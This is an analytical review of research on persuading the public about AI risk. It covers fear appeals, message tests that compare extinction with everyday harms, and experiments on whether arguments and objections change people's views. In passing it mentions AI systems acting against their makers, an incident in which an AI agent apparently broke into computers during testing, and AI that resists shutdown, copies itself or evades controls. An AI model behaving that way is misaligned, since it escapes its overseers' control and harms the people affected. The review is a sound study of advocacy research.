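Engagious's conclusion that a real event was needed is still plausible, even though it seems to conflict with Ward's experiment, in which an invented story about a nerve agent worried readers more than true stories about other AI harms. People already believe nerve agents exist, but they doubted that an AI would act against its makers' wishes. A real case should do more than a vivid one to overcome that doubt.

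The firm also tested a script in favour of AI. Participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, long life, food and the economy, nor did they accept that AI would solve the problem of its own energy demand. People seem to disbelieve extraordinary claims whether they are hopeful or frightening. However, a company with a real interest in the outcome might have written a better script.

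### When fear backfires

Frightening an audience doesn't necessarily help an advocate, because people sometimes protect themselves from a frightening message by deciding that it isn't true. The best-known evidence for this concerns climate change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011.

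In the first, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley read an article that began with facts about global warming from a United Nations panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce emissions. Students who read about solutions became more open to believing in global warming. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they strongly believed that the world is just and people get what they deserve.

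In the second experiment, 45 volunteers watched a video of innocent children in danger. Half of them had first unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, to make them think of the world as just. They became more sceptical about global warming and less willing to change how they lived than the other half. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer explain that terrible news threatens people's belief in a just and orderly world, and that people protect this belief by denying the news. They concluded that appeals to fear can backfire, especially when they offer no clear solution.

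Advocates should not put much weight on this finding. Both experiments were very small, and only the first compared a message that offered solutions with one that didn't. Ten years later, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to give a dependable answer, and proposed to repeat the work with 6,860 people. Feinberg was on the team, so the original researchers themselves thought the finding needed checking. The team also described the backfire as limited to people who strongly believe in a just world.

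The evidence that fear helps is also mixed. In 2018, a team reported that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel readier for activism. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample and found neither effect.

Much larger tests show that fear can improve one outcome and do little for the others. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports on 11 approaches tried on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages most increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media, raising it by 12% according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But belief in climate change rose most when the researchers made the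 problem feel closer, and support for climate policies rose most when people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future about what they were doing to help.

The effects were generally small and occurred mainly among people who weren't sceptical to begin with, which gives less reason to hope that the right message will win over doubters. Writing the letter was effective, but reading AI-written letters from 2050 had no detectable effect on policy support in the trial with American parents. Describing their own efforts reminds people that they can do something, which they may not feel when reading a letter from the future.

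*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 US residents to speak up, take political action or give money on climate change. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), positive messages moved people to act together. Advocates may therefore get attention with fear, but they probably also need to offer some hope if they want people to campaign for a law.

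### Something people can do about it

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* outlines a widely used theory from research on health campaigns that explains when fear works. According to the theory, a frightened person can try to control the danger by taking the step the message recommends, such as getting vaccinated, or control the fear by resisting the message, for instance by telling herself that the danger is exaggerated.

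Whether people act on a frightening warning or dismiss it seems to depend partly on whether they think they can do what it recommends. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an early review by Witte and Allen, who pooled experiments and found that frightening messages can change behaviour as long as people believe they can avert the threat. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* draws on the same review to explain that a message is more likely to backfire when people feel unable to follow its recommendation. A later and larger review by Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that appeals to fear work overall.

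Offering a remedy as simple as vaccination doesn't guarantee that a warning will succeed, though. In one study, pictures of sick children, meant to show parents why vaccination matters, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. A warning may also change attitudes without changing behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured what people did. In that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

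The theory is harder to apply to AI because people can't protect themselves from an AI takeover the way they can get vaccinated against a disease. A frightened citizen can support a law, but the law will work only if Congress passes it, companies obey it and other countries don't race ahead. The trucker Ron Theusch said there was nothing he could do to control AI, and fear is most likely to turn into dismissal or resignation when people believe this.

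The end of the Engagious script may have mattered as much as the Hugging Face story. It listed six measures: government testing of AI systems for risks, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. The summary doesn't mention a version of the script without these measures, so their effect on belief is unknown.

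Participants' remaining doubts were mostly about whether the measures would work. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific steps to the general idea of "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that the United States would bind itself while China did not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. A speaker who has just frightened these people needs answers to such questions, which another example of what AI could do won't provide.

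The choice of example also affects which remedies seem possible. Yudkowsky's story leaves people little to do except stop anyone from building such an AI, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just heard about the danger. Examples of hacked computers suggest easier remedies, such as safer smart meters, but a listener may settle for those. An advocate who tells the Hugging Face story could instead ask for outside testing before a company gives its agents access to the internet. A listener doesn't need to know any chemistry to understand that request, and it doesn't depend on guessing which route an AI would take.

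## Extinction or everyday harms: what the public responds to

When researchers ask people to compare warnings about AI, human extinction usually ranks near the bottom, while lost jobs, harm to children or environmental damage rank near the top. Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk to the public about everyday harms and keep extinction for other audiences. But extinction warnings may still persuade some people, and laws to protect jobs or children wouldn't necessarily prevent a loss of control over AI.

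### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for messages about everyday harms. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

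Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), makes people choose between messages, because many people give everything a high mark on an ordinary rating scale.

Suppose 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows (the numbers are invented). A simple score for each message is the share of people who saw it and picked it as most compelling, minus the share who picked it as least compelling.

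| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jobs | 45 | 5 | +0.40 |
| children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| extinction | 5 | 60 | −0.55 |

The scores add up to zero, so unless all four messages tie, at least one gets a negative score even if all four are persuasive. If every message became twice as persuasive, people would make the same choices and the scores wouldn't change. The 60 people who put extinction last might still have signed a petition after reading about it, and the 45 who put jobs first might not have signed anything. Analysts often use a statistical model instead of simple counting, but those scores are also relative.

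In the real survey, messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

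Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance probably explains little of the ranking. The wording could explain more, because each theme had only three messages. One message accounted for the low average for mental health, and the other two averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues work in campaigning and policy, two of them at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Their ranking could still be right, but someone who believed in extinction messages might have written three better ones.

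The message that did so badly was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." This first-person story is the most vivid line the paper quotes, and it describes something that could happen to a reader today, since many people now talk to chatbots about their problems. Its failure suggests that vividness and closeness to readers' lives aren't enough. Perhaps readers didn't believe the story, or couldn't see what a petition would do about the problem.

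"Concrete" in the paper's title means close to daily life. The survey compared themes, so it can't show whether an extinction message would do better if it explained how the catastrophe would happen. The weapons result suggests it might. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, even though such weapons are far from most people's daily lives. As with the nerve-agent story in Ward's experiment, people can fear such a weapon without believing that an AI would want anything. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute part of this result to worries about global security at the time, and found that the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

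The focus groups give another reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The most successful message can therefore still lead people to take a course rather than write to Congress.

### Three proposed reasons for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction messages are weak. People avoid thinking about death, and when a message reminds them of it, they defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage best with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They illustrate this last point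 with an exotic example, swarms of nanomachines that take people apart.

The survey tested none of these explanations. It recorded which messages people preferred, and it did not measure anxiety about death, understanding of growth or personal relevance. The paper acknowledges that it borrows the theories from other fields and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

The results only partly fit the theories. If reminders of death put people off, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too. So should the children theme, because focus-group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had died by suicide after becoming involved with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that a child's death is easy for a parent to imagine. They also argue that the 1983 film *The Day After* could move people about nuclear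 war because many viewers remembered bombed cities. If they are right, personal relevance explains the results and the avoidance of death adds little. Readers also don't need to understand exponential growth to follow a short message saying that AI might kill everyone.

A simpler explanation is that many people find extinction unlikely and so prefer a message about something they expect to happen. This would also fit the objections to the 2023 statement that Rethink Priorities collected. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by giving people the same extinction message with and without an explicit mention of death, and asking how likely they think the danger is.

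The paper also uses Google searches as evidence. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of three deaths, in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the third. Since the first two deaths prompted few searches for regulation, the rise after the third may be partly due to the lawsuit that followed or to events unrelated to suicide.

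The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 and sorted them into 20 groups by attitude, to find those easiest to mobilise. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own office jobs, while "World Guardians" are older, better off and more worried about society than about themselves. Both are more politically active than average. The message test questioned different people four months later, and the paper breaks down its results by characteristics such as age, sex and vote, not by these groups. It is therefore still a guess that everyday harms would move the two recommended groups most.

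### A British trial and a petition

A randomised trial from March 2026 also suggests that extinction motivates people less than other AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports that the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

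The index's top score is exactly 100, which suggests that it measures each harm against the most successful one. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. The essay doesn't report how many people signed after reading about extinction, which would be the most useful number for an advocate.

Together the two studies suggest that the theme people respond to most depends on which themes are included. Jobs came first in the United States, where the environment wasn't among the six themes, but well behind the environment in Britain. A ranking of 16 worries about AI by Clearer Thinking, a group that studies decision-making, put misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top. It measured how worrying people found each issue, and people don't always act on what worries them most. The essay makes this point about jobs, which often top surveys of concern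 but came only halfway up the British index.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also compares real campaigns. About 300 people came to the largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while over 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, so the numbers aren't comparable. But the residents knew exactly which building they wanted to stop and who could refuse permission for it, an advantage no extinction campaign has.

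The essay claims that concern is collapsing, and says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, cite the same 2025 research as showing that this concern has held steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions. Quinnipiac's 2026 poll also found widespread concern about human survival, so advocates should check the claim of a collapse before repeating it.

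### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers.

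In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

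The next table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. "Capability" is how likely people thought AI was to cause the harm, or to be able to cause it. "Impact" is how serious they thought the harm would be if it happened. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of comparisons, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as a sign that the result isn't due to chance.

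| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Catastrophe: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Present harms: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
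| Present harms: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though only one did so clearly. The seventh fell by 0.42 in May, as the critics would predict. That fall did not recur in June with more people, and a rough calculation from the June result suggests that any fall was no larger than about 0.2 points. Half the participants in May were British, and each person rated only one statement, which may explain some of the difference.

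Participants rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact, whatever they had read. This supports the simpler explanation for extinction's low ranking in message tests, which is that people can believe a catastrophe would be serious without expecting one.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, overstates the experiments when it takes them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi asked individuals for ratings soon after a single reading, and a person can raise one rating without lowering the other. A parliament with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise says that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the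 attention of regulators. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### What one message does to policy support

To learn whether reading a message changes what people want the government to do, researchers have to compare readers with people who didn't read it, because a ranking doesn't show this.

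In May 2024 about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read a matching article on the benefits, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The benefits article improved expectations by 0.40 and made no clear difference to support for regulation. A warning about everyday harms can therefore raise support for regulation, but the increase here was about a quarter as large as the change in expectations.

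The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which left 829 and 877 people in the article groups and 1,330 in the control group. The groups may therefore not have been comparable, and the true effects may be somewhat different.

In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that a positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Companies will probably use similar messages to answer advocates who base their case on environmental harm.

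The length of a message may also matter. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some people a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no such sentence and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. One sentence is unlikely to have much effect, and the survey took place before most people had used a chatbot.

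Longer messages about extinction have done better. In one experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk all raised support for regulation compared with a control group. The hopeful appeal raised it most, partly because readers came to think that regulation would work. In a small pilot described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This is weak evidence because the pilot had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. The larger experiment is better evidence that a theme can persuade people who read it on its own, even if it loses a contest with other themes.

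Bringing a job threat closer in time did little to raise concern. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey by Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang. Participants read that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or were given no date. Those who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed than those who expected it decades later. People may be more worried now that AI is more common at work, but the result suggests that an urgent message about jobs will not necessarily mobilise them.

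### Whether support carries over

Trippenbach and colleagues still want laws that would prevent a catastrophe, and they expect concern about everyday harms to produce them indirectly. If parents, workers and patients all complain about AI, lawmakers have a reason to act, and the laws they pass can reach further than the original complaints. A suicide linked to a chatbot might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against a loss of control. The paper cites environmental policy as a precedent, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda.

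*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers a closer example. After a coroner partly blamed online content for the death of Molly Russell, a British girl, campaigners used her case to argue about how companies design their platforms. The Online Safety Act that followed went well beyond the original case, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The extensions the essay describes concern abusive images, harmful content and children's access to services. They show that a law can grow to cover similar harms, but a rule about AI systems that resist being switched off would be a much bigger step.

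So far the American response to chatbot harms has also been narrow. California passed a law on companion chatbots, two senators proposed banning them for minors, and the company Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stall at shallow measures such as age restrictions, which might calm the public without making later regulation any easier.

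The most direct remedy for each worry shows how different the resulting laws could be:

| Worry | Direct remedy | Likely effect on loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost jobs | retraining, income support, limits on replacing staff | little, unless the limits slow AI development |
| Chatbots and children | age limits, parental controls, liability | none from age limits, some from liability |
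| Data centres | refusing planning permission | slower growth in computing power, or growth somewhere else |
| AI agents that break into computers | outside testing, incident reports, limits on internet access | direct |

Even a broad measure can miss the danger if lawmakers write it for a different problem. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't check whether an AI will get around its controls. The Hugging Face incident took place while OpenAI was testing its own models, so a law that applies only once a product reaches customers might not have covered it.

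The groups may also want opposite things. A worker who fears losing her job might be satisfied with a share of the company's profits, but that would not make its AI easier to control. In one online discussion of such alliances, a commenter argued that a complete halt to AI development would now cause a recession. If so, people who joined a campaign to protect their jobs would have good reason to leave when it called for a halt.

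There is some evidence that a message can raise concern beyond its own topic. In the May 2024 experiment, the article on everyday risks also made people agree more strongly (by 0.31 on a seven-point scale) that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. People with this general attitude of caution might also support measures against loss of control, but the researchers didn't ask about any.

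Support for these measures is already high. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely US voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that 82% agree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce high numbers, but even much lower figures would be majorities. Advocates lack voters who treat the issue as a priority, and talking about everyday harms could help with that. The risk is that a senator who gets a thousand letters about chatbots and children will respond with a law limited to that subject.

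A campaign could reduce that risk by choosing its demand before its message. If it wants outside testing of AI agents, including those that a company uses only internally, it can ask for that in every letter and petition, whether the text begins with jobs, children or extinction. It can also mention more than one danger, as Engagious did in the script that moved from present problems to future ones. The headline experiments give little reason to fear that mentioning future dangers would reduce concern about present ones. A trial could then randomly assign people to different openings and ask whether they would sign a petition for outside testing.

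## What arguments and counterarguments do to doubters

Most people who read or hear a case for AI risk barely change their views. An advocate can therefore expect only a limited gain from a better example, which is just one part of the case. How much people's views change also seems to depend on how much they already know about the subject and whether anyone shows them the objections.

### Half a point from an essay

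In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran an experiment on the readers of his blog, which he described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. About 3,600 people took part, and about 2,350 of them came back a month later. The last digit of each person's birth date decided which of five essays they read:

- a popular introduction to superintelligence from the website Wait But Why;
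- a draft of Alexander's own list of questions and answers about superintelligence;
- a short, academic essay by Lyle Cantor;
- an essay by Michael Cohen on extinction risk from AI;
- an essay by Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation, which had nothing to do with AI risk and served as a control.

Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained. All four essays on AI did better than the control, but Alexander found no significant difference between them.

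The four essays clearly differed in tone. Readers complained that Cantor's was dry and wordy and leaned on famous names, and some said that Cohen's repelled them. Whether the essays differed in strangeness is less clear, because Alexander didn't rate them for it. Cantor's essay included a well-known odd example, an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, and did only slightly worse than the others at first. Its effect then faded more over the month, which Alexander put down to chance. If a whole essay shifts readers' views by half a point, replacing one example probably makes less difference than that on average, though a really bad example could still drive some readers away.

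Alexander also asked about the separate steps of the argument. Before reading anything, people rated the likelihood that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity at 6.8 out of 10 on average. They gave 5.7 to human-level AI arriving before 2100 and 4.8 to such an AI becoming superintelligent within a year. An exotic example explains how the AI would win, which these readers doubted less than either of the other two claims.

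Slate Star Codex readers were an unusual audience, however. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and most presumably liked Alexander's writing. As one commenter pointed out, people could easily tell what the AI essays were arguing for, and some may have raised their answers out of politeness. The control essay doesn't remove this problem, because it was about simulations and its readers would have felt no such pressure.

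### Objections without answers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found much smaller effects among the general public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was and estimated the probability again.

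In the main poll, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Chance could produce the gap between those who raised their estimate and those who lowered it, so the polls leave some doubt about whether the arguments changed people's estimates at all.

In the first poll, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they found the argument fairly compelling. This confused AI Impacts until it noticed that it had listed counterarguments under each argument. It left them out of two later rounds, and estimates rose overall.

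AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the arguments along with objections to them. One argument is that people dominate other animals because they are cleverer, so a cleverer AI would dominate people. One objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Another argument is that AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies. The objection is that technologies deadly enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. Critics said something similar about Yudkowsky's molecular machines.

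A reader who hadn't thought of the elephants now has a new reason for doubt, which should lower her estimate according to Tversky and Koehler's account of probability judgements. If she had also expected a stronger case, it is reasonable for her to lower it, as in the earlier model of a bad example.

The evidence that objections reversed the effect is weak. The first poll was very small, and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw the objections. A commenter suggested following each objection with a reply, which might cancel the harm and leave readers understanding the argument better. This would be easy to test, and the result would matter because sceptics usually hear the objections before long. A lawmaker can ask her staff for the other side, and a reader can search for it.

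Raising an objection can also go wrong when the reader doesn't hold it. In his essay, Cantor raised the objection that a clever AI would surely realise that paperclips are a stupid use of the world's resources, then asked the reader, "But why do you think that?" One of Alexander's readers had never thought so, felt patronised and stopped reading there. Cantor replied that he had expected most people to raise that objection, and agreed that it was rude to tell readers what they were thinking.

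### Specific and abstract arguments

The two bottom places in the AI Impacts ranking went to very general claims or to authority. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all at raising people's estimates, although advocates use it constantly. Arguments that AI will have "large impacts", that nobody understands how AI systems work inside, or that competition produces bad outcomes also did poorly. Three did best:

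- people who gain much more power through AI may use it in ways that others would consider catastrophic;
- AI will help people develop and obtain other dangerous technologies;
- AI will make events move too fast for people to control.

AI Impacts describes these as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent with its own aims came next. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

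None of this shows that specific arguments beat abstract ones, because all ten arguments are abstract. None includes a particular weapon, victim or sequence of events. The argument about dangerous technologies comes closest to an exotic example, but the technologies are unspecified. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, so repeating the study could easily change the order.

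The argument from expert opinion may have scored low because the experts were less worried than the readers. It included expert estimates of the risk such as 0.4% to 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. A commenter guessed that participants moved towards the experts' number, which would mean that they trusted the experts.

AI Impacts also included a fake argument. It told some people they would read an argument that AI might threaten humanity, then gave them a text saying only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. The fake argument ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of the risk, but third from the top in ratings of how compelling the arguments were. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. This should worry advocates who choose messages by asking people which they find compelling.

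The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave much lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, thinks that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. An average change of 1.3 points is small compared with the differences due to answer format.

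### An evening at Harvard

An in-person talk seems to have moved people more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the subject with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

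The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, whose midpoint is 20 points higher. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) stayed in the same range, while 29 people moved up and 6 moved down.

The size of the change depended on how much people said they had known about the subject before that day:

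| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among the experts comes from two people, so it means little. The rest of the pattern is clearer. All the groups started with similar estimates, so it isn't simply that well-informed people had no room to raise theirs.

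The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how much answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. The audience chose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after such a talk. The two researchers also took part in the talk, Soares as the speaker and Kestin in conversation with him. Forty people's answers to the first survey could not be matched to a second, and those who left early may have been the least impressed.

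Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who has just changed her mind may conclude that she hadn't known much before, and that alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues, such as the idea that AI systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. Estimates still rose. This may be because Soares was there to answer the objections, whereas those in the first AI Impacts poll went unanswered, but the two audiences also differed in many other ways.

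### Two months of argument between forecasters

In the hardest test of argument, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Participants debated online, met in pairs on video calls and had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts.

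The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. About as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them, and their mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

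An earlier tournament had ended the same way. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's views in four months, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. In the 2023 project, each side could state the other's arguments much as the other side did. This makes it less likely that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk, as some readers suspected.

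The two groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest:

| Question | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
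| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics thus expected very capable AI, but they expected it to spread slowly, to lack the robots it would need to control the physical world, and to meet resistance from governments. They also doubted that it would want to kill people and thought killing everyone would be very hard. Their estimate was about ten times higher for the death of 60% of people than for an existential catastrophe. An advocate who claims only that AI could cause terrible harm or take control therefore needs to change such people's minds less than one who insists that everyone will die.

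Some sceptics also considered their own estimates alarming. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. An advocate may be able to win sceptics' support for a law without agreeing with them on the probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't compare a detailed scenario with an abstract argument, but concrete stories came up in the debate, and participants disagreed about their value. One concerned participant thought the sceptics' best arguments included the lack of a "very concrete story for everybody dying". Another thought they included the point that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a forecast. One sceptic dismissed the concerned side's habit of "gaming out doom-loop scenarios". A better story might have satisfied the first complaint, but it would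 still have faced the other two.

The sceptics did say what would change their minds. Their most informative questions were mostly about whether deadly new technologies would actually appear and whether AI systems would show harmful attempts to gain power. Describing a new weapon is therefore unlikely to persuade them as much as its actual development would. The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 1% if this happened and 0.1% if it didn't.

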